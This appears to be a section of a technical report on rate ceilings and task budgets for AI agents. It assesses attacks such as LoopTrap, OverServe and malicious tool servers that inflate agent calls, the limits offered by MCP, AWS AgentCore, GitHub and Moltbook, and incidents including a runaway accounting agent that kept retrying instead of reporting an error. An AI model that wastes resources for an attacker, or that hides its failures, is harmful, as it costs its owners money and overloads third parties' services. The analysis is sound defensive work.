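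The app test differs because its agents work by writing code. The agent made 2,722 requests in at most 60 rounds, so it averaged at least 45 per round, far more than the burst allowance of ten. If all the requests went to one service, the per-pair ceiling would spread them over at least 11 minutes. This is the only result in the four papers where the ceiling would clearly have slowed the requests, and it would still have let them all through eventually.

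### Tokens and tool checks in OverServe

The increase in token use depends on whether repeated text is counted. In a comparison on two tasks, calls rose by a factor of 7 to 10 and total tokens by a median factor of 8.7. Most of those tokens were repeated because the agent resent its whole history to the model at every step. Yu and colleagues estimate that the token factor would fall to 1.62 if the provider could store and reuse the repeated text. A token ceiling that excludes reused text would therefore miss most of the increase in calls, although reuse would also save the provider much of the cost. The study didn't measure actual bills.

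In the same comparison, the researchers tested a version of LoopTrap that they had adapted to use an added tool. It increased the number of calls by a factor of 2 to 10 on Qwen3.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models are not immune to this kind of attack. The LoopTrap tools failed a source code review, but the OverServe tools passed.

Most other checks also accepted the tools. Five scanning methods flagged none of the 22, and four research detectors flagged 3, 1, 0 and 6. This is unsurprising because each tool works as described and stops after one reply. The waste comes from how often the agent calls it. The researchers did not test rate limits. They limited rounds as part of the set-up and did not compare those limits with other defences.

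### What a task budget would stop

Total budgets suit most of these attacks better than rate ceilings, but a budget has to count the right thing. One can test this with the limits from *Bounded Autonomy*, which allow each run 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds. The table assumes that a model writes 100 tokens a second and that the LoopTrap task normally takes ten steps of one second each:

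| Attack | Per-pair ceiling of 4 a second | Task budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Flux answering each other | no effect | ends the exchange after 35 minutes instead of nine days |
| Malicious tool server, 6 long calls | no effect | no effect |
| LoopTrap, average case | no effect | no effect at 36 steps |
| LoopTrap, extreme case | no effect | stops at 100 steps instead of 250 |
| OverServe, 200 calls | no effect | stops at about 100 calls |
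| OverServe, 2,722 requests from code | spreads them over 11 minutes or more | stops at 400 requests |

The first row assumes that the whole exchange counts as one task. If every incoming message started a new task with a new budget, Ash and Flux could have continued indefinitely. The last row assumes that the budget counts requests as they leave the agent's machine. A budget that counted each piece of code the agent runs as one call would register at most 60 calls, however many requests the code sent.

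The malicious tool server gets past all three parts of the budget because it needs only six tool calls, about as many model calls, and roughly 15 minutes. Only a limit on model tokens or money would stop it. A limit of 10,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times the highest normal average in the experiment, would cut the cost of the attack by at least 80%. But Mistral Large could still use 115 times its normal amount on questions that usually take it 87 tokens. Separate budgets for each kind of task would be tighter, though the operator would need enough records of honest use to set them.

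Agents can also make too many calls without any abuse. In another part of the Qwen3.8 experiment, the customer added an unrelated request about payroll that none of the tools could carry out. The agent searched through its ordinary tools for a way to do it and made about 26 calls instead of 4. A budget of four times normal use would have stopped it at 16 calls. That would have saved money, since the search could not succeed, but a slightly harder task that the agent could finish might take just as many calls.

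When a budget runs out, an honest user's loss depends on when the waste occurs. In OverServe, the agent has usually finished the real work before it starts to wait, so the software can stop it and keep the result. The malicious tool server holds back its answer until the last call, so stopping early may leave the user with nothing. An operator could ask the user whether to continue, which would also alert the user to the unusual cost.

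A budget for each task doesn't limit how many tasks an attacker starts. In OverServe, the attacker is a paying customer whom the provider can identify, so the provider can also cap each customer's monthly use. In LoopTrap, the agent's owner is the victim, and a cap on the owner would limit the bill but could also stop the owner's other work. Someone other than the owner started the Agents of Chaos loop, but the owner paid for it, so the limiter would have to record who requested the work as well as which agent did it.

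A new-contact limit would do little against most of these attacks, because the extra calls go to a partner or tool that the agent already uses. LoopTrap may be an exception if a longer search takes the agent to new websites. Xu and colleagues tested one agent at a time, but they expect that a compromised agent could pass false reports of progress directly to others. The spread would then depend on how many agents it contacts before detection, as in the worm model, and on the share of them that believe the reports. They did not measure that share, because their tests track how much longer an agent works and not whether it passes the misleading text on.

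## Ceilings in deployed agent gateways and networks

Several companies now offer request ceilings in the software that connects agents, and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, has had some since early 2026. Product documents describe what an operator can limit but give little evidence of how well the limits work. A live network such as Moltbook shows how agents behave under limits, but it is hard to tell which changes the limits caused without a comparison group.

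### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires tool servers to check inputs, control access and limit rates, but its whole rule on rate limiting is "Rate limit tool invocations". It doesn't specify a limit or a key, the property a limiter uses to group requests, such as the caller's account or the tool's name. A server could comply by capping all its callers together at a million calls an hour, or by capping each agent at 4 calls a second.

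Human approval, by contrast, is only a recommendation in the protocol. If an agent runs unattended, the server's limit may be the only restriction on how many calls it makes.

A server can apply a per-pair ceiling only if it knows who is calling. A draft of the Model Context Protocol requires every request to include details of the client software, which a server could use to count requests from each client. But the client supplies these details itself and could falsify them, so the server would still need a verified login.

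The protocol's advice on errors could also make rate-limit refusals worse. It recommends that client software show the model any error that arises while a tool runs, so that the model can correct a mistake, such as a date in the wrong format, and try again. But if a server reports a rate-limit refusal in the same way, the model may rewrite a valid request and resend it immediately. The client software should recognise these refusals and wait.

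A gateway can count requests in place of individual servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that intercepts every tool call and response and combines rate limits with threat detection and a permanent log.

### Amazon's AgentCore gateway

AWS added rate limits to its AgentCore gateway in August 2026. The gateway passes calls to tools, language models and other agents, including those that use the Agent-to-Agent Protocol. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes limits on requests per second or minute, model tokens per minute, and requests open at once. AWS calls the last of these "connections per second", although it is a count of open requests, not a rate.

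The operator chooses the keys, which can include the target's name, the tool, the model and fields from the caller's verified identity. A limit with both a target and a caller as keys is a true per-pair ceiling. The running example needs two limits:

| Keys | Values | Rate | Kind of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| target and calling agent | the shared service, any agent | 4 a second | per-pair |
| target | the shared service | 40 a second | per-target |

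"Any agent" is a wildcard that counts each agent's requests separately, so one entry covers all 20 callers. An entry with wildcards for both keys would cover every pair on the gateway. Without wildcards, the operator would have to list every pair. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* lists a maximum of 1,000 entries per limit, and 33 agents that may all call one another would exceed it with 1,056 ordered pairs.

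The gateway has no new-contact limit because none of its measures counts how many different targets a caller has contacted. AWS's examples also set only a rate and a period, with no separate burst allowance.

AWS warns customers not to treat these limits as their only security barrier. The gateway lets a request through if the limiter is unavailable or can't find the value of a key in the request. A caller that matches no entry is subject only to AWS's own quotas, so AWS recommends adding a wildcard entry to catch such callers.

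Another weakness is that the gateway applies rate limits before it checks whether a caller may use the target, so requests that fail the permission check still use up some of the allowance. With only the per-target ceiling, an agent barred from the shared service could send 40 requests a second and leave nothing for the honest callers, even though every request is rejected. The per-pair ceiling would limit that agent to 4 requests a second, because the gateway evaluates limits with more keys first and stops at the first refusal. AWS's remedy is to give barred callers a rate limit of zero.

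An operator can cut off a compromised agent in the same way. The change takes up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway, so an agent sending 4 requests a second can make up to 120 more requests before it is cut off.

Limits on model tokens react more slowly because the gateway can deduct output tokens only after the model has replied. It estimates and deducts the input tokens before it forwards a request. Suppose an agent with a limit of 20,000 model tokens a minute sends ten requests at once, each with 500 tokens of input. The gateway deducts 5,000 tokens and forwards all ten requests. If each reply runs to 16,384 tokens, the maximum in Zhou and colleagues' tests of malicious tool servers, the agent uses about 169,000 tokens, more than eight times its limit, before the gateway can count the output. A cap on the number of requests open at once would reduce the excess.

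### When several agents share one allowance

In AWS's worked example, each user in the lowest class is limited to 20 requests a minute, and the class as a whole is limited to 100. The individual limit keeps one user from using up the class's allowance, though five users at their full rate still can.

A ceiling of 20 requests a minute may be enough for a person but too low for that person's agents. One agent makes about 7 model calls a minute at the 8.3-second interval that Zheng and colleagues measured in tool loops. Three agents doing legitimate work in parallel for one user would make about 22 calls a minute, and the gateway would start refusing some of those calls. If each model call also led to a tool call through the same gateway, two such agents would exceed the ceiling.

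Whether the agents share the user's allowance depends on how they log in. If an agent exchanges the user's credential for one that acts on the user's behalf, the gateway counts its calls as the user's. This lets operators trace the calls back to whoever asked for the work, which helps when one request leads to many. But the agent has a separate allowance for every user whose credential it holds. If an attacker took over an agent that served 100 users of the lowest class, their individual limits would add up to 2,000 requests a minute. The group limit would hold the total to 100 requests a minute, but everyone else in the group would be shut out.

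An agent can log in under its own identity instead of a user's. All its calls then count together, regardless of which user prompted them, and per-user limits no longer apply to them. AWS advises adding a limit on a field that identifies the agent. One demanding user can still use up the agent's allowance unless the operator also limits how often each user may call the agent.

### Limits on starting other agents

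GitHub, which hosts software projects, lets customers run agents automatically when something happens in a project, such as a new bug report. The main danger here is that one run starts others. The limits in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* therefore mostly count runs and handovers:

- The owner of a workflow (a set of automatic steps) can allow each user between 1 and 10 runs in a period of up to three hours.
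- By default, one run may assign work to only one agent and may start only one other workflow.
- When a workflow creates an issue or posts a comment through GitHub's own automation account, this doesn't trigger further workflows.

The limit on runs applies to each pair of a user as caller and a workflow as target. GitHub's controls can't set a ceiling between two named agents. The limit on handovers partly serves the same purpose by keeping the fan-out at 1.

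A limit of 1 prevents exponential growth, but a chain of runs can still continue indefinitely. GitHub's default 20-minute timeout ends one agent's work but not the chain. An owner can also set the workflow to stop running after a period such as 48 hours, and can require a person to approve each new start.

GitHub waits 10 seconds between assignments to agents and 5 seconds between workflow starts, and customers can't turn these delays off. The default maximum is one of each, so the delays take effect only when an owner raises it. Five assignments then take about 40 seconds, which spreads the load over time but doesn't reduce it.

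By default, the limit on runs does not apply to anyone with permission to change the project. This spares the people who use the workflows most, but also exempts an attacker who has taken over one of their accounts. The owner can remove the exemption.

### Moltbook's limits and its missing one

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. An agent joins by installing instructions that tell it to fetch a checklist from the site at regular intervals and carry it out. The operators could therefore slow agents down by refusing requests or by changing the checklist.

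Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, traced the rules through 41 archived copies of these instructions. From 31 January, an account could post at most 100 comments a day, with at least 20 seconds between them. From 8 February, a new account could make only 3 posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours and join one new community. These limits all counted an account's activity across the whole site. There was no ceiling on requests from one agent to another, so an account could direct all 100 of its daily comments at a single victim. Such concentration was common, with a single account other than the discussion's author writing at least five comments in 58,747 discussions.

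Registration had no effective limit at first. It took one call that required no login, although a person was then supposed to confirm the account by e-mail and with a post on X. The security researcher Gal Nagli reported that his agent had registered about 500,000 accounts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at over a million registered agents within the first week, so one agent may have created up to half of them. The archive contains posts from only 175,886 agents over 78 days, so most registered accounts seem to have stayed silent.

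Even a strict limit on each account would do little against registration on that scale. If each account were limited to 3 posts on its first day, 500,000 accounts could still publish 1.5 million.

A limit per X account only moves the problem of false identities from Moltbook to X, where one person can open many accounts. About 71% of the X accounts linked to Moltbook agents had a default picture and no description. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms because 99.99% of the linked accounts controlled just one agent, but this doesn't follow, since one person could hold many of them.

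### Did Moltbook enforce its limits?

The records suggest that the comment limit often failed. On its busiest day for comments, in early February, the site received 2.2 million. At the limit of 100 comments per account, that would have required at least 22,000 accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report just over 15,000 active agents a day at that time, although the figure for the busiest day may have been higher.

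One account made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. A limit of 100 comments a day would have allowed 4,000 comments over the 40 days of the study. The account may have been exempt, or it may have done much of this before the limit began, but otherwise a working limiter would have stopped most of it.

Some new accounts also exceeded their limit of 3 posts. After the limit took effect, new accounts averaged 3.57 posts on their first day.

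### Posting surges and spam

The two large collections of Moltbook data differ on Moltbook's busiest day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a daily peak of 148,897 posts on 11 or 12 February, while Gautam and colleagues give 371,085 for 9 February.

Differences in data collection probably explain much of the gap. Gautam and colleagues' collector requested the newest 50 posts every two minutes, a maximum of 36,000 a day. They estimate that it caught fewer than 10% of the posts on 9 February, apparently taking 371,085 as the number created, not the number collected. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted the posts that their own crawler retrieved. If it missed much of the surge on 9 February, the peak would seem to fall a few days later. The difference is reversed for comments, with 6.7 million from 40 days in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and only 1.2 million from 78 days in the other archive. Neither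 collection is complete enough to show exactly how much traffic a limiter faced.

Both peaks could have occurred even if every account obeyed a fairly strict limit, such as one post every 30 minutes. Each account could then make 48 posts a day, so the lower peak would have needed at least 3,103 accounts and the higher one 7,731. Moltbook had 33,790 active agents on 11 February, enough for 1.6 million posts a day at that rate. Only a ceiling on posts across the whole site would have bounded the total.

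The surges were small in computing terms. Even 371,085 posts a day is about 4 a second, a tenth of the per-target ceiling in the running example. The harm was mainly clutter, which depends on what the posts contain, and a request ceiling limits only how many are sent.

The figures for spam differ because the teams measured different things. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 10.0% of posts carry a spam flag. Gautam and colleagues count a post as duplicate spam if the same account used the same title more than once, and find that 14.3% of posts qualify. Both figures probably understate the amount of spam. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64.1% of the posts in Moltbook's largest community were automatic commands to create cryptocurrency tokens. These roughly 533,000 posts make up 41% of everything they collected.

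### What followed each change of the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat six changes to the instructions as natural experiments and compare the site before and after each one, usually over seven days. They conclude that hard constraints work on agents and soft guidance doesn't. For every change, though, something else could explain the result:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened | Other possible explanation |
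|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | no visible effect | fast growth may have hidden one |
| 5 February | agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% | the number of posts surged |
| 8 February | limits on new accounts | first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 | comments collapsed across the site |
| 14 February | ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the largest community | such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day | all posts there fell |
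| 25 February | agents must solve a puzzle before a post appears | posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the spam share nearly doubled | Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time |
| about 1 March | new checklist, which discourages needless posts | posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day | only four days of data |

Most of the drop in comments from new accounts probably had causes other than the new limits, although it looks like their clearest effect. A new account made about 29 comments on its first day before the change and 0.4 afterwards, far below the permitted 20. A ceiling of 20 would have cut off the heaviest commenters, but it doesn't explain why a typical newcomer almost stopped commenting. Comments across the whole site also fell, from a peak of 2.2 million a day to below 10,000 a few days after the change. The newcomers had changed too. Nearly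 three times as many arrived in the week after the rule, and many of them may have come only to create tokens.

The cryptocurrency ban has a similar problem. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so nearly all of the drop came from a general fall in posting.

In March, a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and the number of posts halved. If the instruction caused the drop, a network can reduce honest agents' traffic without a ceiling, just by asking them to post less, but a hijacked agent would have no reason to comply.

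Moltbook could have measured a limit's effect by applying it to a random half of new accounts and comparing the two halves over the same days. Growth, spam trends and other rule changes would then have affected both halves alike.

### A fee on automatic traders in Oslo

*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018), a study of the Oslo Stock Exchange, comes closer to such a comparison, though the automatic callers were trading programs and not language-model agents. High-frequency traders use programs that place, change and cancel orders within fractions of a second. These messages use up computing capacity at the exchange and at other traders, but the sender usually pays nothing for them. The study examines what happened after the exchange began, in September 2012, to charge for messages that rarely led to a trade.

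The charge was 0.05 Norwegian kroner for each order message above 70 per executed order, calculated monthly. A trader with 100 executed orders and 10,000 counted messages would pay for 3,000 of them, or 150 kroner. A trader willing to pay can keep sending messages, so the charge is not a ceiling.

The exchange's message count left out orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, and changes that improved an order's price or volume, because these help other people to trade. The exchange also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so traders couldn't improve their ratio with tiny trades.

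Jørgensen and colleagues measured market quality mainly by the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and the depth, which is the amount on offer at those prices. A narrow spread and a large depth make trading cheaper. The averages for the whole market were:

| Measure | September–November 2011 | January–May 2012 | September–November 2012, with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
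| Orders per trade | 24.4 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Spread | 3.43% | 2.84% | 2.82% |
| Depth, in thousands of kroner | 200 | 267 | 291 |

The market did not get worse, but orders per trade fell mostly before the fee. The further drop from 17.3 to 16.7 is small enough to be chance.

To separate the fee's effect from such trends, the researchers compared stocks whose order-to-trade ratio had exceeded 50 on at least one day early in 2012 with stocks whose ratio had not. The fee should have affected mainly the first group. Between May and September, orders per trade fell by about 11 more in that group than in the other, but neither this difference nor the changes in spread and depth were statistically significant.

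The spread may still have widened meaningfully, even though the estimated change is not significant. In the simpler of the two models, the margin of error includes a widening of up to about 0.43 percentage points, or 15% of the average spread. In the other model, the upper limit is about 9%. Spreads in Oslo narrowed slightly relative to those on other exchanges that trade the same stocks, which is more reassuring, but this evidence is also weak.

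Individual traders did seem to react to the fee. Jørgensen and colleagues found 64 cases where a trader sent more than 50 orders per trade in one stock in May. By September, the ratio had fallen by an average of 36% in these cases, while it had risen by 54% in the others. Some of this would have happened without a fee, because unusually high ratios tend to fall back toward normal.

Similar charges did more harm elsewhere. Italy's exchange charged for daily ratios above 100, with no exemption for useful orders. Friederich and Payne (2014) studied that penalty in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, and Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 15% rise in spreads there. In Canada, spreads rose 9% after the regulator began to charge for messages as well as trades. Jørgensen and colleagues attribute Oslo's better result to its exemptions. That is plausible, but the three markets differed in other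 ways, and Canadian traders didn't know in advance what they would pay.

Exemptions matter because a high ratio isn't proof of abuse. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, report that traders in US stock markets cancel 97% of their orders before a trade occurs. They find that high ratios arise legitimately when prices move quickly or when a stock trades on several exchanges.

A service that agents call could charge in the same way for requests beyond a certain number per finished task. This would catch an agent that checks the same job dozens of times, even if it checks too slowly to reach a rate ceiling. The service could exempt checks that are far enough apart, much as Oslo exempted orders that lasted more than a second. But the agent's owner would pay the fee, so it would encourage the owner to fix a wasteful agent but wouldn't deter an attacker who had taken control of it.

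## Incident reports

Owners, investigators and journalists sometimes publish accounts of how an agent or a service failed. These incident reports can show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory, and in what order the events occurred. They can't show how often that failure happens, because organisations publish few of their failures and have little reason to write about a loop that a ceiling stopped after ten calls. Readers can only estimate what a different ceiling would have changed, and the estimate depends on how the agent would have reacted to refusals and when somebody would have noticed.

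### The accounting agent

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultants, describes an accounting agent that ran out of control without any attacker. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges, and disrupted business transactions.

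Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the sequence. A global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile irregularities in its ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. Instead of reporting the error, the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt caused another burst of paid calls. Churchill says the loop disrupted real transactions because the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases. His own company runs agents and promotes its way of limiting them, and outsiders can't check the details because nobody has named the financial company.

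If the loop lasted the full hour, the agent averaged 4.2 calls a second at $3.33 each. That is about 35 times as fast as the tool loops on the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, where a call came every 8.3 seconds. The agent therefore probably made many calls in parallel or from a script. At a constant cost per call, different limits would have given these results over the hour:

| Limit | Calls | Cost |
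|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 calls a second, with a burst of 10 | 14,410 | about $48,000 |
| 1 call a second | 3,600 | $12,000 |
| Total budget of 200 calls | 200 | about $670 |

The running example's ceiling of 4 calls a second would have saved only about $2,000, because the agent's average call rate was barely above it. If the loop lasted half an hour, the agent made more than 8 calls a second, and the ceiling would have halved the calls in that time. To hold the cost to $1,000 an hour with a rate ceiling alone, the company would have had to limit the agent to one call every 12 seconds.

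These figures assume that the loop would have ended at the same moment under any limit. But if someone noticed it because transactions were failing, a slower loop might have run longer. At one call a second, the agent would have reached the same $50,000 after a little over four hours. The cost per call may also have risen during the loop. If the agent reread a growing history at each step, its early calls cost the least, and the first 3,600 would have cost less than $12,000.

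The agent's response to a refusal is harder to predict. It had already kept trying after one tool failed, so it might have done the same after a 429, paying for another model call each time. Churchill argues that a check before each paid call would have ended the loop, and imagines the agent stopping when its two-hundredth call hits a rate cap. But a rate cap alone would let the next call through a moment later. To stop the agent for good, the company would have needed a total budget, or software that halts the agent after a refusal and alerts a person. A budget of 200 calls would have run out in under a minute. It might also have been too small for a legitimate reconciliation, but neither Churchill nor Help Net Security gives a figure for the agent's normal use.

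A budget limit also has to take effect before the money is spent. InfoQ (2026) discusses two other cases of large cloud bills from agents and warns that AWS's budget-based controls work "at invoice time". It recommends alerts on actions such as starting a server or calling a model, and a separate account for each agent, where the operator can forbid large servers and any models the agent doesn't need. InfoQ claims that existing controls would have blocked the calls in both cases. This is more plausible than most such claims because a ban applies to the first forbidden request, however fast the agent is, but nobody has tested it on those incidents.

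### The $1.6 million weekend

*API Cost Protection*, an article by Zuplo, which sells gateways for online services, repeats a March 2026 story from the trade publication SD Times about a much larger bill. An unnamed company let agents use its contract-review service, which cost $1.58 per document to run. On a Friday evening, a call timed out and an agent began to retry. By Monday it had submitted each of about 1,000 contracts about 1,000 times, at a total cost of about $1.6 million. The gateway accepted every call because the credentials were valid, the agent had permission and the traffic stayed within the rate limit.

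The story is unconfirmed, and Zuplo, the vendor retelling it, sells protection against such bills. Zuplo uses it to support the view that a slow retry loop passes every rate limit, but the story's figures only partly support this. If the weekend lasted 60 hours, the agent averaged 4.6 calls a second, slightly faster than the accounting agent, though each contract came back only about once every three and a half minutes. Over the same 60 hours, a ceiling of 4 calls a second would have cut the bill by about 14%, and a ceiling of 1 a second would have cut it to about $341,000. The company's limit was evidently looser than either, or didn't count all the calls together.

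Even $341,000 is a great deal to pay for 1,000 contracts, so a rate ceiling was the wrong main defence. A limit of three attempts per contract would have worked far better and capped the cost of the batch at $4,740. The service could also have stored each finished review and returned it when the same contract came in again. The company was still paying for reviews when the agent timed out, so the service had presumably finished many that the agent never received.

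Zuplo describes another case, from February 2026, in which somebody stole a key for Google's Gemini models from a startup with three developers. The thief ran up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours, while the startup normally spent $180 a month. The charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, a thirtieth of the accounting agent's rate. We can't tell which rate ceiling would have restrained the thief without knowing the price per call. A spending cap doesn't depend on that price, and a cap of $1,000, more than five times the startup's usual monthly bill, would have stopped the thief after about 35 minutes at the average pace.

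### One request to OpenAI's crawler

A missing limit can also harm a third party. In January 2025 Benjamin Flesch, a German security researcher, disclosed a flaw in one of ChatGPT's interfaces, and the AI Incident Database keeps his disclosure as *Report 4541* (2025). The interface took a list of web links, and OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches web pages, sent one request for each link. OpenAI didn't cap the length of the list or check whether several links led to the same page, so an attacker could fill the list with links to one victim's website.

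The amplification factor was the number of links in the request. Flesch's demonstration used 50, and he wrote that one request could contain many thousands. OpenAI also set no limit on simultaneous connections to one website, so the crawler's requests could all arrive together.

A ceiling on everything the crawler sent to a given website, whichever user had asked for it, would have helped. At 4 requests a second, an attacker's first list of 5,000 links would have taken about 21 minutes to send, and the crawler would have had to discard or queue the lists that followed. A ceiling on the attacker's own requests to the interface would have done little, because even one request every ten seconds, with 5,000 links in each, would have sent the victim an average of 500 requests a second, ten times what the service in the running example can handle. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could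 enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) reports that Flesch recommended rate limits, a strict cap on the number of links and a filter for duplicates. The cap on links is the simplest of these because it limits the amplification factor directly.

The victim had weaker options. In the log that Flesch published, the crawler's requests come from several network addresses within the same second, so a website that limited each address separately would have counted only part of the flood against each limit. The requests all carried the crawler's name, so a website could have applied one limit to that name, but it would then have refused some legitimate visits on behalf of ChatGPT's users.

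The disclosure shows that the flaw existed and how large the amplification factor could be, but it does not measure damage to a real website. Fifty requests would not disrupt most sites. Flesch rated the severity at 8.6 out of 10, mainly because the attack was easy and needed no special access.

Flesch says he reported the flaw to OpenAI's security contacts, its support and privacy staff and its public code repositories, as well as to Microsoft, which owned the servers that sent the requests. By 10 January neither company had acknowledged it. OpenAI later disabled the interface, and the demonstration stopped working, according to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*. Flesch says the companies ignored or dismissed his reports until news outlets covered the story. An estimate of harm under a request ceiling should therefore include the time the operator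 takes to act on a warning, which can be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

There is a longer record of ordinary outages than of incidents with AI agents. In some outages, a service stays overloaded after the original fault has gone, as in the crash example from Google's book on running large services. Researchers call this a metastable failure. To study how common these failures are, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. They identified 21 cases, including four each at Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft's cloud service. Another case from inside Twitter, where two of the researchers worked, brought the total to 22 at 11 organisations.

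A metastable failure begins in a service that can handle its normal load but has too little spare capacity to recover from a large disturbance. A trigger, such as a surge of requests or a faulty update, then overloads it. Some reaction to the overload creates more work or reduces capacity further, which keeps the service overloaded after the trigger is gone. Retries were that reaction in more than half of the 21 public cases.

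Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. The operator adds a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, which lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 can reach the database, ten times its capacity. A ceiling of 300 at the database would refuse most of them at first, but the database could still answer the rest. Each answer could go back into the cache, so refusals would gradually fall.

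The service in the running example could fail in the same way, although ordinary traffic uses only 40% of its capacity. Suppose it goes down briefly and each caller makes up to three attempts per request. When it comes back, it receives 60 attempts a second but can handle only 50. If the overload makes every answer arrive too late, the callers keep retrying and the service never catches up. The per-target ceiling of 40 can prevent this if refusing a request takes little work. The service accepts two thirds of the attempts and answers them promptly, so fewer requests need a retry. The load soon falls to about 29 attempts a second, which is below the ceiling, and then returns to 20.

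About 45% of the triggers in the study were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved surges in load. Many incidents had several triggers. A ceiling on callers' requests can reduce a surge, but a fixed ceiling can be far too high if a bug cuts capacity.

Recovery usually required engineers to reduce the load. In over 55% of cases they did so directly, by throttling traffic, dropping requests or changing the work that the service accepted. In an AWS outage in September 2015, for example, they paused one class of operations and added capacity. These measures make some requests fail or wait that would have succeeded on a healthy service, but the alternative can be a longer outage for everyone. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM in 2021 lasted more than three days. At AWS in December 2021, a bug set off a surge and retries sustained it. The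 outage disrupted airlines, payment systems and household appliances for 9.3 hours, and engineers again shed load to end it.

These percentages need some care. Huang and colleagues searched for signs that included retries and certain remedies, and they paid attention to load shedding because metastable failures often require it, so retries and load shedding were likely to be common among the cases they found. The reports also varied in detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, so the study is a poor guide to how often mild ones occur or end by themselves. It does show that metastable failures recur among serious outages, including at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade.

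The study can't show which services would have survived with a lower ceiling, but an operator could try to predict this for its own service before an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations and test versions of a service to predict when it is vulnerable, and demonstrates the method on a simple example. An operator could use a similar model to compare ceilings and retry rules, though the prediction would only be as accurate as the model of how callers react.

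### A failure in Google's quota checks

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud services failed because of a fault in Service Control, the system that checks customers' quotas and other policies. Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on the cause. Google had installed a new version of the software region by region, which should have revealed any fault before it reached every customer. However, the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the installation. When such a change came, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, it contained blank fields that the software couldn't handle. Google manages quotas globally, so its databases copied the change around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region.

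The restarts caused a further problem in the largest regions. Service Control's tasks all started at once and overloaded the database they depended on, according to the part of Google's report that its customer Ventrata reposted. The tasks lacked exponential backoff with randomised delays, which would have spread out their attempts. Engineers throttled the creation of new tasks and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a record compiled from status pages, lists the whole incident as lasting 7 hours and 27 minutes.

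An invented example shows why throttling can speed up a recovery. Suppose 1,000 tasks must each read 100 records when they start, and the database can supply 5,000 records a second, so serving them all takes 20 seconds. If the tasks all start at once, share the database equally and give up after 5 seconds, none finishes, and they all begin again. If the operator starts 40 tasks a second, the database needs to supply only 4,000 records a second, and all the tasks are running after about 25 seconds. Too low a rate would prolong the outage, since starting one task a second would take almost 17 minutes. Google's engineers had to choose a rate during the incident, and their report doesn't establish how long a faster or slower restart would have taken.

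Request ceilings between agents create the same dependence on a limiter. Google's outage shows what can happen when a system refuses calls because its limiter has failed. AWS's AgentCore gateway avoids this by letting calls through uncounted when its limiter fails.

The incident is also a reason to change the limits themselves cautiously. Google introduced the new code gradually but the new policy data almost instantly. Agent operators sometimes need that speed to cut off a compromised agent. They could allow an immediate block on a single agent but stage any change that affects all agents, starting with a few callers.

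### Activity spread over many agents or targets

Some incidents involve so many targets that counting the calls to any one of them reveals little. In another of Mandiant's cases, an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had altered, and the attacker then used the session to spread a self-copying program across about 100 of the company's code repositories. If the program needed only one contact per repository, a limit of one new contact per second would have delayed it by less than two minutes. A limit of one per hour would have given the company about four days to react, but Mandiant gives no timings, so it is unclear whether that would have been enough. Mandiant recommends checking packages before installation and keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach, which would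 have addressed the cause of the spread.

Each agent's traffic can be just as light when many agents take part. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 60 messages in a day, for a total of 60,000. Each agent averages only one message every 24 minutes, so a per-caller ceiling of 10 a second would block none of them unless an agent sent more than 10 within a second.
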